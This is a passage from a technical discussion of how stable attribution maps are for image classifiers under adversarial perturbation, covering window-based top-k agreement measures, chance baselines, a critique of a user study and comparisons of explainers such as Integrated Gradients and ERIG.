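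OSR also doesn't address the attacks of Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al., which already keep the output nearly fixed. If the images these attacks produce lie in the OSR neighbourhood, the average can mask them.

A model can also behave differently at two points where its outputs are equal. In the earlier example $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2^2$, the gradient turned by 45 degrees between two nearby points with the same output. An OSR score can still include this kind of network fragility.

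The output condition is still useful in a worst-case search. PGD can maximise the change in the attribution subject to $\|x' - x\| \le r$ and $|z_y(x') - z_y(x)| \le \kappa$, with a penalty for breaking the second condition. Repeating the search with $\kappa$ at 5, 0.5 and 0.05 would show how much of the score depends on a change in the logit. If the score stays high at 0.05, a drop in the logit cannot be the main reason.

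### Important pixels that move only slightly

Distances between attributions can also exaggerate the change a user would notice. Suppose a map consists of a vertical line one pixel wide, and a perturbation moves the line one column to the right. Top-$k$ overlap falls to zero, and the relative ℓ2 change is 1.41. Both numbers would be the same if the line had moved to the other side of the picture.

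Kamath and colleagues therefore count a top pixel as preserved if the other map has a top pixel nearby. For a window of $(2w+1) \times (2w+1)$ pixels, let $N_w(T)$ be all the pixels that lie in a window around some member of $T$. Their precision measure is

$$\frac{|T_k(x) \cap N_w(T_k(x'))|}{k},$$

and their recall measure swaps the roles of the two maps. With $w = 0$, both reduce to ordinary overlap.

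On one flower photograph, the top-$k$ attack of Ghorbani and colleagues reduced the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels to 14 per cent. When pixels could match within a 3 × 3 window, precision was 37 per cent, and with a 5 × 5 window it was 62 per cent. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the average for Integrated Gradients rose from near 40 per cent without windows to above 90 per cent with 3 × 3 windows. Much of the apparent damage in those attacks therefore came from top-ranked pixels shifting a short distance.

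A second change concerns maps whose top pixels all crowd into one small region. Kamath and colleagues pick the highest-scoring pixel, exclude the window around it, and repeat until they have $k$ pixels that are spaced apart. The following results are for random changes of sign on ImageNet, with a ResNet50 without adversarial training:

| Explainer | Top-1,000 overlap | Recall, 7 × 7 windows | Recall, 7 × 7 windows, spaced pixels |
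|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 38% | 79% | 83% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 71% | 84% |

The plain gradient looks the most stable of the three in the first two columns and the least stable in the last.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a chance level. If the top 1,000 pixels of two unrelated maps were scattered at random over a 224 × 224 image, ordinary overlap would be about 2 per cent, but recall with 7 × 7 windows would be about 63 per cent. If each map's top pixels instead formed a solid block in a random place, that recall would be about 3 per cent. A recall of 71 per cent on ImageNet may therefore be well above chance or close to it, depending on how scattered the maps are. On MNIST, where $k$ is 100 and there are 784 pixels, chance recall with 3 × 3 windows is about 71 per cent for scattered pixels and 18 per cent for solid blocks.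 Kamath and colleagues prove that wider windows never lower the agreement, so anyone using the measure should fix the window size before seeing the results.

The high scores also come from attacks that did not target these measures. Kamath and colleagues rewrote the top-$k$ attack to reduce precision with 3 × 3 windows, but the new version was weaker than the original, even by that measure. They take this as a sign that such attacks need new ideas. Agreement in the true worst case could be much lower than they report.

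Kamath and colleagues also define a smoother alternative that may be easier to attack. It replaces each score in the map with the average over its window, and PGD can increase the ℓ2 distance between two such maps. In the line example, averaging over 3 × 3 windows reduces the relative change for a one-column shift from 1.41 to 0.82, and averaging over 7 × 7 windows reduces it to 0.53. For a shift across the picture, the relative change stays at 1.41.

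Kamath and colleagues' evidence that people prefer the local measures is weak. Participants saw a flower photograph with two maps, one for the original image and one for a perturbed copy, without knowing which was which. The paper reports that 70 per cent of the answers agreed with the local measure and 30 per cent with top-$k$ overlap. But it counted three kinds of answer as agreement with the local measure: the maps look the same, they differ but both relate to the image, or the perturbed map is better. Only a preference for the original map counted as agreement with top-$k$ overlap. Choosing among these four answers at random would have produced agreement with the local measure 75 per cent of the time.

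Tolerating small shifts also makes sense only for images. In a loan application, the column next to "existing debt" might be "income", and moving the weight from one to the other changes the advice the applicant receives.

### Comparing explainers on one model

A sensitivity score is most useful for comparing explainers on the same model and inputs, with the same radius and an equally strong search. Even then, the result can depend on how the score is normalised. On a vision transformer trained to recognise pet breeds, Myana and colleagues found that ERIG had the lowest max-sensitivity of six explainers, 0.0064 against 0.0105 for the next best. But its relative input stability was the worst of the six, at 26.0, compared with 10.2 for Integrated Gradients.

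The better explainer also depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which faithful explanations helped people more when they audited a model for compliance, while robust ones helped more when they reasoned about what would happen in new cases. An auditor may need to see a sharp local change that a more robust explanation would average out.

No comparison of this kind shows that an explanation is true. Yeh and colleagues tested explanations against a known answer. Each image showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model that relied only on the picture and another that relied only on the caption, then asked 16 people to infer from the explanations which half the model had used. People answered correctly 88 per cent of the time with an explanation designed to minimise infidelity when either half is removed, and 47 per cent of the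 time with the plain gradient. SmoothGrad, which had lowered the gradient's sensitivity in most of their other tests, raised the gradient's accuracy to 50 per cent, the same as guessing.
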